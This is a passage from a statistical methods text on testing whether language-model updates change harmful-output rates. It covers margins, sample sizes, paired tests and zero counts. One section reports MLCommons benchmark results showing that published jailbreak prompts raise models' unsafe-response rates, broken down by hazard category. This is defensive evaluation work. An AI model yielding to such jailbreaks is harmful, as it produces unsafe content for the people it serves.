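The absolute difference is statistically more convenient. White and colleagues consider it reasonable to choose the scale that needs the smaller sample, but only if clinical considerations do not determine the choice. When harms are rare, clinical considerations often do determine it. Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, warn that a fixed absolute margin can allow a large relative increase when the baseline is low. They cite TARGIT-A, a trial that met its margin of 2.5 percentage points although the relative risk of recurrence was above 2. They also suggest expressing the margin as the number of people treated for each additional bad outcome, which is one divided by the margin. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow one additional harmful output in every 200 responses.

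Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020) give the case for both the absolute and the relative scale in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*. If only the number of bad outcomes matters, a rise from 5% to 10% is as bad as one from 45% to 50%, since both add 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. But many investigators would consider the first rise worse, perhaps because they expect relative effects to carry over better to other outcomes.

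That expectation is less reliable when a model gets worse, because the risk ratio carries over poorly if an update causes new failures. In that case, a difference margin is more suitable when baselines are low, unless the update has mainly made the model worse at the kinds of request that already caused trouble. The developer will often not know whether to expect new failures or more of the existing ones.

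To help with the choice, White and colleagues suggest asking what would be unacceptable if the baseline turned out different. Suppose a developer expects the old model's rate to be 1%, but it turns out to be 0.2%. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would then allow the new model a rate of 0.7%, which is 3.5 times as many harmful outputs, while a margin of 1.5 times would allow only 0.3%. A developer who finds the first margin too lax and the second too strict needs one in between.

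### Margins that change with the baseline

Quartagno and colleagues define a *non-inferiority frontier* as a curve that gives the highest acceptable new rate for every possible baseline. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio each produce such a curve. Quartagno and colleagues propose another, which keeps the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates constant. This difference has no intuitive meaning, but the number of observations required hardly depends on the baseline, and the margins fall between those of the other two curves. The table shows all three curves applied to a language model, with margins that coincide at a baseline of 1%, and the number of prompts per model needed for 80% power.

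| Baseline | Highest acceptable rate: difference / arcsine / ratio | Prompts per model: difference / arcsine / ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.7% / 0.45% / 0.3% | 1,300 / 7,700 / 48,000 |
| 1% | 1.5% / 1.5% / 1.5% | 6,200 / 7,700 / 9,500 |
| 5% | 5.5% / 6.0% / 7.5% | 29,800 / 7,700 / 1,800 |

The figure of 1,300 is only rough, because the tester would expect just two or three harmful outputs from each model and the approximation is poor for such small counts. Even so, a lower baseline than expected clearly makes a difference margin easy to meet and a ratio margin very hard to meet, while a higher one has the opposite effect.

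The antibiotics trial ran into this problem when an interim analysis found an overall failure rate of 12.5% instead of the expected 5%. The five-point margin would have limited the new treatment's failure rate to 17.5%, and the trial's power to show that the treatment met this limit had fallen from 90% to below 60%. Letting the failure rate double would have raised the limit to 25%. The investigators chose 20%, close to the 19.5% that the arcsine curve gives.

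White and colleagues recommend planning for a control group whose failure rate differs from the expected one. In their design, the *smooth away from expected* frontier, the margin stays at five percentage points while the control rate is within about two points of the expected 5%. Beyond that, the margin moves gradually towards limits that the investigators have agreed in advance. In their example, the new treatment's failure rate must be below 4% if the control rate is 1%, and below 16% if the control rate is 9%. To compensate for adjusting the margin after seeing data, the analysts use a stricter significance level of 0.75% whenever they change it. Power at the expected rate is 87% instead of 90%, and it stays above 70% for control rates from 1% to 10%. However, the chance of wrongly accepting a treatment that is exactly at the margin reaches 4.7%, compared with the 2.5% that the standard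 design allows.

Unlike a clinical trial team, a developer can test the old model before fixing the margin. It should do this with a different batch of responses from the one used in the comparison. Li and colleagues simulated trials that used the same control results both to convert the margin to another scale and to make the comparison, and some versions produced far too many false passes. The developer must also set the margin before it sees any results from the new model, since otherwise it could choose one that the new model happens to meet.

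### Drift over several releases

A margin limits how much the harmful-output rate can worsen in one release, but the increases accumulate over several. If each release may have up to 1.2 times the rate of the one before, six releases can multiply the rate by 1.2⁶, or about 3. A 1% rate can then become 3% even though every release counted as "no worse" than the last. Difference margins accumulate too, and six increases of 0.5 percentage points take a model from 1% to 4%.

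Medical researchers call this *biocreep*. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four treatments, each tested against the previous one, in which the last is 40% less effective than the original standard.

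The threefold rise is a worst case, and its likelihood depends on how the developer applies the margin. In a proper non-inferiority test, a model whose true rate is exactly 1.2 times the old one passes only 2.5% of the time, so six such increases in a row are unlikely. A model at 1.1 times passes about a quarter of the time, if the test has 80% power for an unchanged model. But if the developer only checks that the *observed* ratio is no higher than 1.2, a model at 1.2 times passes about half the time, and the rate could drift upwards quickly. Repeating a failed test until the model passes has a similar effect.

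The remedy is to keep a fixed point of comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on trials of migraine drugs, recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled results of the reference drug. A developer could require each release's rate of harmful outputs to be at most 1.2 times that of the previous release and at most 1.5 times that of a named earlier release. Two successive increases of 1.2 times from the named release would be acceptable (1.44 times in total), but a third would not (1.73 times). The developer would have to keep the earlier model available and rerun it whenever the prompts or the grader change.

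Comparison with competitors can cause the same drift across a whole industry. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines provisions in company safety frameworks that let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rationale is that this would hardly change the total risk. GovAI argues that this is true only under certain conditions, and that companies may misjudge both a competitor's capabilities and its safeguards.

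The rationale fails when harms add up across companies. Suppose two companies each receive 50,000 risky messages a week and their models fail on 1% of them, producing 1,000 harmful outputs in total. If one company's rate doubles, the total rises to 1,500. If the other then relaxes its safeguards to match, it is no worse than its competitor, but the total rises to 2,000. GovAI expects accident risks, such as harmful health advice, to grow with the number of users in this way. The argument for matching is stronger for deliberate misuse, because someone who needs only one compliant model can already use the competitor's. Even then, GovAI warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases go unnoticed and accumulate.

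*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers measure added risk inconsistently, sometimes against a world without modern AI and sometimes against the riskiest models already available. Only the baseline without modern AI stays fixed when a new model comes out. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

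### Testing a training method on several models

A researcher who has developed a training method wants to predict its effect on a model not yet tested. Suppose the method reduces the harmful-output rate from 20% to 8% in one model, from 4% to 1.6% in another and from 1% to 0.4% in a third. The risk differences are 12, 2.4 and 0.6 points, and their average, 5 points, does not match the reduction in any of the models. Subtracting that average from a fourth model's baseline of 2% would give a rate of −3%. The risk ratio is 0.4 in all three models, and applying it to the fourth gives a predicted rate of 0.8%.

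Real results will be less tidy, so the researcher should check whether the ratio changes with the baseline. If the method fixes 60% of failures but also makes 0.2% of harmless responses harmful, the three ratios become 0.41, 0.45 and 0.60. A ratio that rises as the baseline falls suggests that the method is causing new failures. Plotting each model's new rate against its old rate is then more informative than averaging the ratios. If the method affects all the models similarly, the points lie close to a straight line. The line's height at a baseline of zero estimates the share of harmless responses that the method makes harmful, and its slope is close to the share of old failures that remain. A few models are enough to suggest such a line but not to establish it.

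### How MLCommons grades resistance to jailbreaks

The MLCommons benchmark uses all three kinds of measure. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with openly available weights, using 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories. Each model received every prompt both plain and inside jailbreaks from the published literature. This compares two conditions for the same model rather than two versions, but the arithmetic is the same. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on jailbreak prompts. The benchmark calls this increase of 7.57 percentage points the *resilience gap*. The ratio of the two rates is 1.68.

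One of the grades is absolute, and the other four are relative to a reference system. The benchmark's reference system is the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts. The table shows what the grades require when the reference system's unsafe rate is 10% and when it is 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 10% | Reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
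| Very Good | At most half the reference | up to 5% | up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 5% to 15% | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times | 15% to 30% | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 30% or more | 6% or more |

A system with an unsafe rate of 4% is Very Good against the first reference and Fair against the second. Ghosh and colleagues intended this kind of shift. They calibrated the grades to the best widely accessible systems of the day and expected the reference to improve, which would raise the standard for everyone. Relative grades suit a buyer choosing among current products, and they partly cancel grading errors that affect all systems alike. A developer can't use them to determine whether a model is safe enough to release, because a system can match a reference that itself fails too often. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns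 that even a good result does not mean a model is safe, only that the test has not found critical weaknesses.

The Excellent grade sets a ceiling of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe responses, but the jailbreak benchmark has too few plain prompts to verify it. Each model is tested on 264 plain prompts, so a single unsafe response gives a rate of 0.38%, and a model can earn the grade only by having none. Even then, its true rate could still be well above 0.1%.

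The results by hazard show how much the choice of measure affects a ranking. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.7 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 4.9 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.3 |
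| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.3 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 2.8 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.2 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.1 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 |

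Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate by more percentage points for Non-Violent Crimes than for Child Sexual Exploitation (11.59 against 9.57), but by a smaller ratio (2.3 against 2.8). Child Sexual Exploitation ranks fifth of the eleven hazards by percentage-point gap and third by ratio, but has the lowest unsafe rate under attack. Neither the gap nor the ratio is roughly constant across hazards. The rates under attack vary least, from about 15% to 23%, so most of the variation in both measures comes from differences in the rates for plain prompts.

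The results on plain prompts are based on very few unsafe responses. With 24 prompts and eight models, each hazard has 192 plain responses, so the 1.56% for Violent Crimes appears to be 3 unsafe responses. One more would have lowered the ratio from 10.7 to 8, and one fewer would have raised it to 16, but either change would have moved the gap by only half a percentage point. Three more unsafe plain responses for Child Sexual Exploitation would have put its ratio below that of Non-Violent Crimes. The grader's frequent errors add to the uncertainty.

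How MLCommons chose the prompts also affects the baseline. It kept only prompts that had produced unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models in a screening round, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard, and that hazards with a high baseline have less room to get worse. The gap and the ratio both depend on this selection, but the ratio is more sensitive because it divides by the baseline.

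For a developer deciding which hazard to work on first, the rate under attack is the best starting point of the three because it is closest to what an attacker would obtain. But it doesn't account for how much harm a failure in each category does, so the developer has to add its own judgement of that. Ranking hazards by the rate alone would put Intellectual Property first and Child Sexual Exploitation last, an order few developers would follow. The benchmark's overall rate has the same weakness because it gives all eleven hazards equal weight.

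## How many prompts each claim needs

To detect a halving of the harmful-output rate, a developer needs 432 prompts per model if the old rate was 10% and about 235,000 if it was 0.02%. By the same formula, however, a fall of one percentage point takes fewer prompts to detect when the old rate was lower.

### The formula

Suppose each version answers its own random sample of *n* prompts, with one response per prompt. A response scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. If the true rate is *p*, the variance of one score is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of *n* independent scores is p(1 − p) ÷ n. The test compares two such averages, and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. The square root of that sum is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one. With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one,

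**standard error = √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ n}**

At a two-sided significance level of 5%, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie far enough above this cut-off that random error pulls the result below it in only 20% of tests. In a normal distribution, 20% of results fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the average, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a sample-size formula for language-model tests from the same two conditions. Setting p₀ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

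**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²**

Here z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, which makes the first factor 7.85. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each model needs 7.85 × 295 = 2,316 prompts. A stricter significance level raises z₁, and higher power raises z₂. With 90% power, z₂ is 1.28, and detecting the same fall takes about 3,100 prompts per model.

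Textbooks often use a variant, given in *Statistical primer*, that calculates the significance cut-off from the average of the two rates. The choice of formula makes little difference to the sample size. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the variant to plan a surgical trial with rates of 10% and 5% and gets 433 patients per arm, while the formula above gives 432.

### Halving compared with a one-point fall

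| Old rate | Prompts per model to detect a halving | Prompts per model to detect a one-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 39,200 |
| 10% | 432 | 13,500 |
| 2% | 2,316 | 2,316 |
| 1% | 4,670 | possible only if the rate falls to zero |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | impossible |
| 0.02% | 235,000 | impossible |

The second column grows because a halving removes fewer and fewer outputs as the baseline falls. If the risk ratio is *r*, the new rate is r × p₀. At low rates, 1 − p is close to 1, so the bracket in the formula is about p₀(1 + r), while the squared difference is p₀²(1 − r)². One p₀ cancels, which leaves

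**n ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r) ÷ [(1 − r)² × p₀]**

Showing that the rate of harmful outputs has halved takes about 47 ÷ p₀ prompts per model, where p₀ is the baseline rate. A baseline ten times lower needs ten times as many prompts, and a developer has to double the number of prompts to show each further halving. Showing a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, the next halving takes 9,400 and the one after that takes 18,800.

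For a fixed difference, the denominator stays the same and only the bracketed term changes. The bracketed term is largest when the rates are near 50%, where single responses are hardest to predict, and shrinks as the rates approach zero. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies the formula near 50% and finds that detecting a difference of five points takes about 1,600 model runs on each side. From a 10% baseline, detecting the same difference takes 432 runs on each side.

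At a given baseline, the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the change to be detected. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the rule that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. This rule is approximate for rates. From a baseline of 10%, detecting a fall of 2.5 points takes about 2,000 prompts, 4.6 times as many as detecting a fall of 5 points. Planning for a larger improvement therefore requires fewer prompts, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises basing the calculation on the smallest change that would alter the decision, rather than on the change the developer hopes to report.

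### Counting harmful outputs instead of prompts

The developer also has to guess the baseline before the test, and a guess that is too high makes the test too small. A developer who expects 2% plans for 2,316 prompts per model. If the old model's true rate is 1%, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting a halving.

Planning by the number of harmful outputs avoids the guess. Multiplying *n* by the sum of the two rates gives the expected number of harmful outputs from both models together, and at low rates the baseline cancels completely:

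**harmful outputs needed ≈ 7.85 × [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]²**

Detecting a halving takes about 70 harmful outputs across the two models (7.85 × 9). With a 1% baseline, 4,670 prompts per model produce about 47 harmful outputs from the old version and 23 from the new one. With a 0.02% baseline, 235,000 prompts per model produce almost the same numbers. The estimate of 70 is too high when harm is common, since the total needed is 65 at a 10% baseline and 41 at 50%.

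Medical statisticians use the same expression for trials that follow patients until an event occurs. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* attributes it to Freedman, and also gives a formula by Schoenfeld that requires about 65 events for a halving. So few events are enough because almost all the evidence about a ratio is in how they divide between the two groups. 70 harmful outputs should divide about 35 to 35 if nothing has changed, and about 47 to 23 after a halving. The thousands of harmless responses mainly determine how long it takes to collect the harmful ones.

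| Relative reduction | Harmful outputs needed, both models | Prompts per model at a 1% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 22 | 1,730 |
| 50% | 71 | 4,670 |
| 25% | 385 | 21,800 |
| 10% | 2,830 | 148,000 |

*Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* describes trials that set a target number of events and analyse the data once they reach it. A developer can do the same by sending equal numbers of prompts to both versions until they have produced 71 harmful outputs in total. The target should be a little higher for an exact test of how the harmful outputs divide between the versions, because that test has about 76% power with 71.

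The decision to stop has to depend on the total alone. A developer who checks the division after every batch and stops as soon as it is significant will find false improvements far more often than the 5% level implies. Some tests allow continual checking, but they need more data. Kotawala (2026) calculates in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that such a test raises the requirement by a factor of 2.15 for a benchmark of about 12,000 questions.

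### Some reduction, at least this much, or about this much

A significant result supports only the claim that there was some reduction. Suppose each version answers 4,670 prompts and the observed rates are exactly 1% and 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.30 to 0.82, so the data are compatible with any reduction from 18% to 70%.

To claim that the rate fell by *at least* some amount, the developer can use a non-inferiority test in which the margin is that reduction instead of an increase. Adapting the ratio formula that Li and colleagues use gives

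**n = 7.85 × [(1 − p₀) ÷ p₀ + (1 − p₁) ÷ p₁] ÷ [ln(r ÷ claimed ratio)]²**

where *r* is the true risk ratio and the claimed ratio is the highest one the claim allows (0.75 for "at least 25%").

To claim a reduction of *about* a given size, the developer needs a narrow interval around the estimate. The table shows how many prompts each claim needs when the true rates are 1% and 0.5%.

| Claim | Prompts per model |
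|---|---|
| There was some reduction | 4,670 |
| The rate fell by at least 10% | 6,800 |
| The rate fell by at least 25% | 14,200 |
| The rate fell by at least 40% | 70,400 |
| The rate fell by at least 50% | no number is enough |
| The rate fell by about half (ratio between 0.4 and 0.625) | 23,000 |

If the true reduction is exactly 50%, the test will support "at least 50%" only 2.5% of the time, however many prompts the developer uses, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 50% as above it. A developer can realistically show that a rate at least halved only if it fell by clearly more than half. This takes about 8,100 prompts per model if the true reduction is 75%, and about 55,000 if it is 60%.

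An absolute claim can need a different number of prompts from a relative claim, even when both describe the same change. If the baseline is exactly 1%, a fall of at least 0.25 percentage points is the same as a fall of at least 25%, but testing the absolute claim takes about 18,700 prompts instead of 14,200. The relative claim compares the new rate with three quarters of the old rate, so it includes only three quarters of the old rate's random error. In a non-inferiority test, a ratio margin needs more prompts than the equivalent absolute margin because it multiplies the old rate, and so its random error, by a number above 1.

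The range from 0.4 to 0.625 in the last row comes from dividing and multiplying 0.5 by 1.25. With 23,000 prompts per model, the test should produce about 345 harmful outputs, nearly five times as many as detection requires. The same data would give a range of about 0.34 to 0.66 percentage points for the absolute reduction. Narrowing the range for the ratio to between 0.45 and 0.56 would take about 103,000 prompts per model. These figures assume that the observed rates match the true ones, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure of getting an interval this narrow should plan for somewhat more prompts.

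### The size of public test suites

Many public safety tests are much too small to detect a fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%. In the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of tests the size of eight public suites.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
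| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest and SafetyBench are at the two ends of the range for all eight benchmarks. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so neither measures harmful outputs in the usual sense. Kaur includes them because people cite them, like the other six, to support claims that a model is safe to release.

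Kaur used only the size of each suite and assumed a 1% rate for all of them, based on sparse published estimates. A real model's rate would differ from suite to suite. At an assumed baseline of 8%, half of the suites have enough power. Kaur simulated 8,000 tests for each setting, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement. This test needs 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power, while a two-sided test needs 4,670. With a two-sided test, SafetyBench's power would be about 47% and XSTest's below 10%. Kaur also treated the prompts as independent and gave each model a separate sample. Related prompts would lower the power, but comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually raise it.

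The figures show that a comparison on one of these suites can establish little when harm is rare. They don't cover the easier task of putting a limit on a single model's rate. On AdvBench, a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful responses. If the old version produces five, the new one has to produce none for Kaur's test to find a significant improvement. The developer would then report a 100% reduction, even if the true reduction was 50%. Significant results from small tests often exaggerate the true difference in this way, because only an unusually large observed difference can pass the cut-off.

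Claims about separate kinds of harm need even more prompts. A developer who tests eleven categories, each at the 5% level, has a good chance of finding a false change in at least one. The simplest correction divides the significance level by eleven, which multiplies the number of prompts by about 1.7. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in every category would then take about 8,100 prompts per category, or 89,000 in total for each model.

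When the number of prompts is already fixed, the developer can solve the formula for the difference instead and publish the smallest difference that the test had 80% power to detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers disclose private information, does this. The smallest such difference in the disclosure rate was 11.7 percentage points for its main comparison, with 117 cases per group, and 17.2 points for its smaller one, with 50 per group. A test can still find a smaller difference, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, but it will miss it more often.

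### Running both models on the same prompts

Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. The two versions tend to fail on similar prompts, so much of the luck in choosing prompts affects both rates equally and cancels in the difference. To benefit from this, the developer has to analyse the results as pairs. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the prompts on which exactly one version gave a harmful response, because the others don't show which version is better.

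The number of pairs depends on how often the two versions disagree:

**pairs = 7.85 × (share of prompts with disagreement − difference²) ÷ difference²**

Three cases of a fall from 2% to 1% show the range.

| Per 10,000 prompts | Old failures fixed | New failures added | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new failure is also an old one | 100 | 0 | 780 |
| Some new failures | 130 | 30 | 1,250 |
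| The versions fail independently | 198 | 98 | 2,316 |

In the best case, the developer needs a third as many prompts as with separate samples. With 780 pairs, the versions should then disagree on about eight prompts, all in favour of the new version. An exact test needs at least six such disagreements to reach significance, which would occur about 79% of the time. In the worst of the three cases, the formula gives the same number of prompts as for separate samples.

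Miller calls the saving "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it for comparisons generally. It is less clear how much pairing saves for harmful outputs, because most of the evidence comes from tests of ability. Kotawala found that paired analysis cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39) across 40 comparisons between small open-weight models on school-science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Two versions of one model may share more failures than unrelated models do, unless the update targeted those failures.

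A developer planning a paired test should therefore estimate the disagreement between the versions from a pilot. Using a correlation from another benchmark is risky because low failure rates limit how high the correlation can be. With rates of 2% and 1%, the correlation between the versions' failures cannot exceed about 0.70, even if the old version also fails every prompt that the new one fails. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that calculates a sample size from one model's variance and then multiplies it by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028. A developer can easily check a formula by setting the correlation to zero, which should give the figure for separate samples.

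Random variation in the responses increases the number of prompts a paired test needs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same models on the same prompts, always taking the most probable next word. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused changed between runs, because the way a computer batches requests causes small numerical differences that can alter one word and everything after it. The changes nearly cancelled and hardly moved the average, but a paired test would count each one as a fixed or a new failure. If random variation adds 50 apparent fixes and 50 apparent new failures per 10,000 prompts to the best case above, the requirement doubles from 780 pairs to about 1,560. Harmful outputs at a 2% baseline probably change less often than refusals did in that study, and a developer can measure how often by running the old model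 twice on the same prompts.

Paired tests can detect fairly small differences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar's test to look for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. Its final stage used 766 to 2,500 pairs, and the smallest effects it detected were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

### Related prompts and repeated samples

All the numbers so far hold only if each prompt adds independent information. Many test suites contain families of prompts built from one template or paraphrased from one request, and a model that fails on one member of a family is likely to fail on others. Ten paraphrases therefore give the developer less information than ten unrelated prompts would.

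The *design effect* is the factor by which this raises the number of prompts. If families have *m* prompts each and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, then

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The test for a halving from 1% then needs about 8,900 prompts per model instead of 4,670, and the number of harmful outputs rises from about 70 to 134. With 25 prompts per family and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and Kaur notes that the test is then only as informative as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

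Measured design effects can be this large or larger. On a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in each of ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error for one of Anthropic's models was 1.88 times the naive one. The number of prompts needed is proportional to the square of the standard error, so the design effect was about 3.5, and the 2,500 questions carried as much information as about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times the naive one, which implies a design effect of about 9.

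When both versions answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their results on prompts from the same family. Grouping matters little if an update helps equally everywhere, but a great deal if it helps only with certain topics, because the result then depends on which topics the test includes. Kotawala measured this for neighbouring models on a leaderboard whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair of models it was 31.5, which raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621. The correlation for that pair was just 0.036, but the design effect also grows with the number of questions per subject, which averaged 859. A safety suite with a few large categories could have the same problem if a new version improves in only one of them.

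*Repeated samples* of the same prompt form a family too. More responses give a more precise estimate of how the model handles that prompt, but no information about other prompts. If the correlation between responses to one prompt is ρ, repeating it gives at most as much information as 1 ÷ ρ independent responses. The table applies this to a halving of the harmful-output rate from 1% to 0.5%, with separate prompts for each model.

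| Responses per prompt | Prompts (total responses) per model if ρ = 0.1 | Prompts (total responses) per model if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,670 (4,670) | 4,670 (4,670) |
| 5 | 1,310 (6,500) | 2,800 (14,000) |
| 20 | 680 (13,500) | 2,450 (49,000) |

Repeating prompts is useful when good prompts are scarce and responses are cheap to generate. If the developer can obtain more prompts, new ones are a better use of the budget. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how little repeats can add in an extreme case. Language models graded the same item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Responses to risky prompts probably vary more than these graders' ratings.

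*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, matched the majority verdict for its prompt only 92.5% of the time. This advice applies to classifying individual prompts as safe or unsafe. Single responses to many prompts work well for comparing average rates, but a majority verdict could mislead because it would count a prompt that produces harm in 30% of responses as safe. Miller advises against removing the randomness by always taking the most probable word, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between prompts.

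The analysis, like the plan, has to allow for families of prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does so by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a developer who uses those standard errors to plan a test needs about three to six times as many prompts as calculated. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes confidence intervals and significance tests from a table of results for each item.

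Treating repeats as independent can also invalidate a power calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, planned 72 pairs per model by running each of 36 tasks twice. It later used the task as the unit of analysis and acknowledged that the planned power no longer applied, because the choice of 36 tasks was not based on a power calculation.

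Sampling several responses per prompt also makes it easy to confuse the rate of harmful outputs per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses and the others none, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. A developer who used 1.2% as the baseline for a test with one response per prompt would plan for about 3,900 prompts per model to detect a halving, when the test might need nearly 20,000.

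## When a model produces no harmful outputs in the test

Suppose a developer gives 500 prompts to each version, and the old model produces five harmful outputs and the new one none. The observed rates are 1% and 0%, so the risk ratio is 0 and the relative reduction is 100%. Few people would conclude that the new model can never fail, but the usual method can't put an interval around this ratio. It works with the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself has a lopsided distribution, and zero has no logarithm. The variance formula also fails. As Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, give it, the formula is

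**variance of ln(risk ratio) ≈ 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀**

where x₁ and n₁ are the new model's harmful outputs and prompts, and x₀ and n₀ are the old model's. When x₁ is zero, the first term divides by zero. A zero for the old model makes the ratio infinite, and zeros for both leave 0 ÷ 0, which has no value.

The risk difference can be calculated in all three cases, and here it is one percentage point. Its textbook standard error is misleading, though. The new model contributes p(1 − p) ÷ n to the variance, which is zero when p is zero, so the formula treats the new model's rate as known exactly. The resulting interval, 0.13 to 1.87 points, reflects only the uncertainty about the old model's rate. If neither model produced a harmful output in 500 responses, the interval would run from 0 to 0, as though the two rates were known to be identical.

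### Adding a small number to the counts

The most common fix is a *continuity correction*, in which the analyst adds a small number, usually 0.5, to the harmful and harmless counts of both models. The new model's rate becomes 0.5 in 501 and the old model's 5.5 in 501. The usual formulas then work again, but the result depends heavily on the number added.

| Added to each count | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
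|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00004 to 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.005 to 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.38 |

With equal numbers of prompts, the corrected ratio is c ÷ (5 + c), where 5 is the observed count of harmful outputs from the other model and c is the number the analyst chooses to add to each count. A developer could therefore report a reduction of 98%, 91% or 83% from the same test by adding 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Cochrane warns that the 0.5 correction usually biases estimates towards no difference and makes them look less precise than they are.

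Wei and colleagues compared several corrections on 100,000 simulated datasets per setting. Their groups had 10 or 50 members, but at a rate of 5%, a group of 50 would average 2.5 events, the same as 500 prompts at a rate of 0.5%. At low baselines, adding 0.5 gave the widest intervals. In most settings these were also the most conservative, meaning they contained the true ratio more often than their confidence level required. Adding 1 gave the narrowest intervals, but for some true ratios these missed the true ratio too often.

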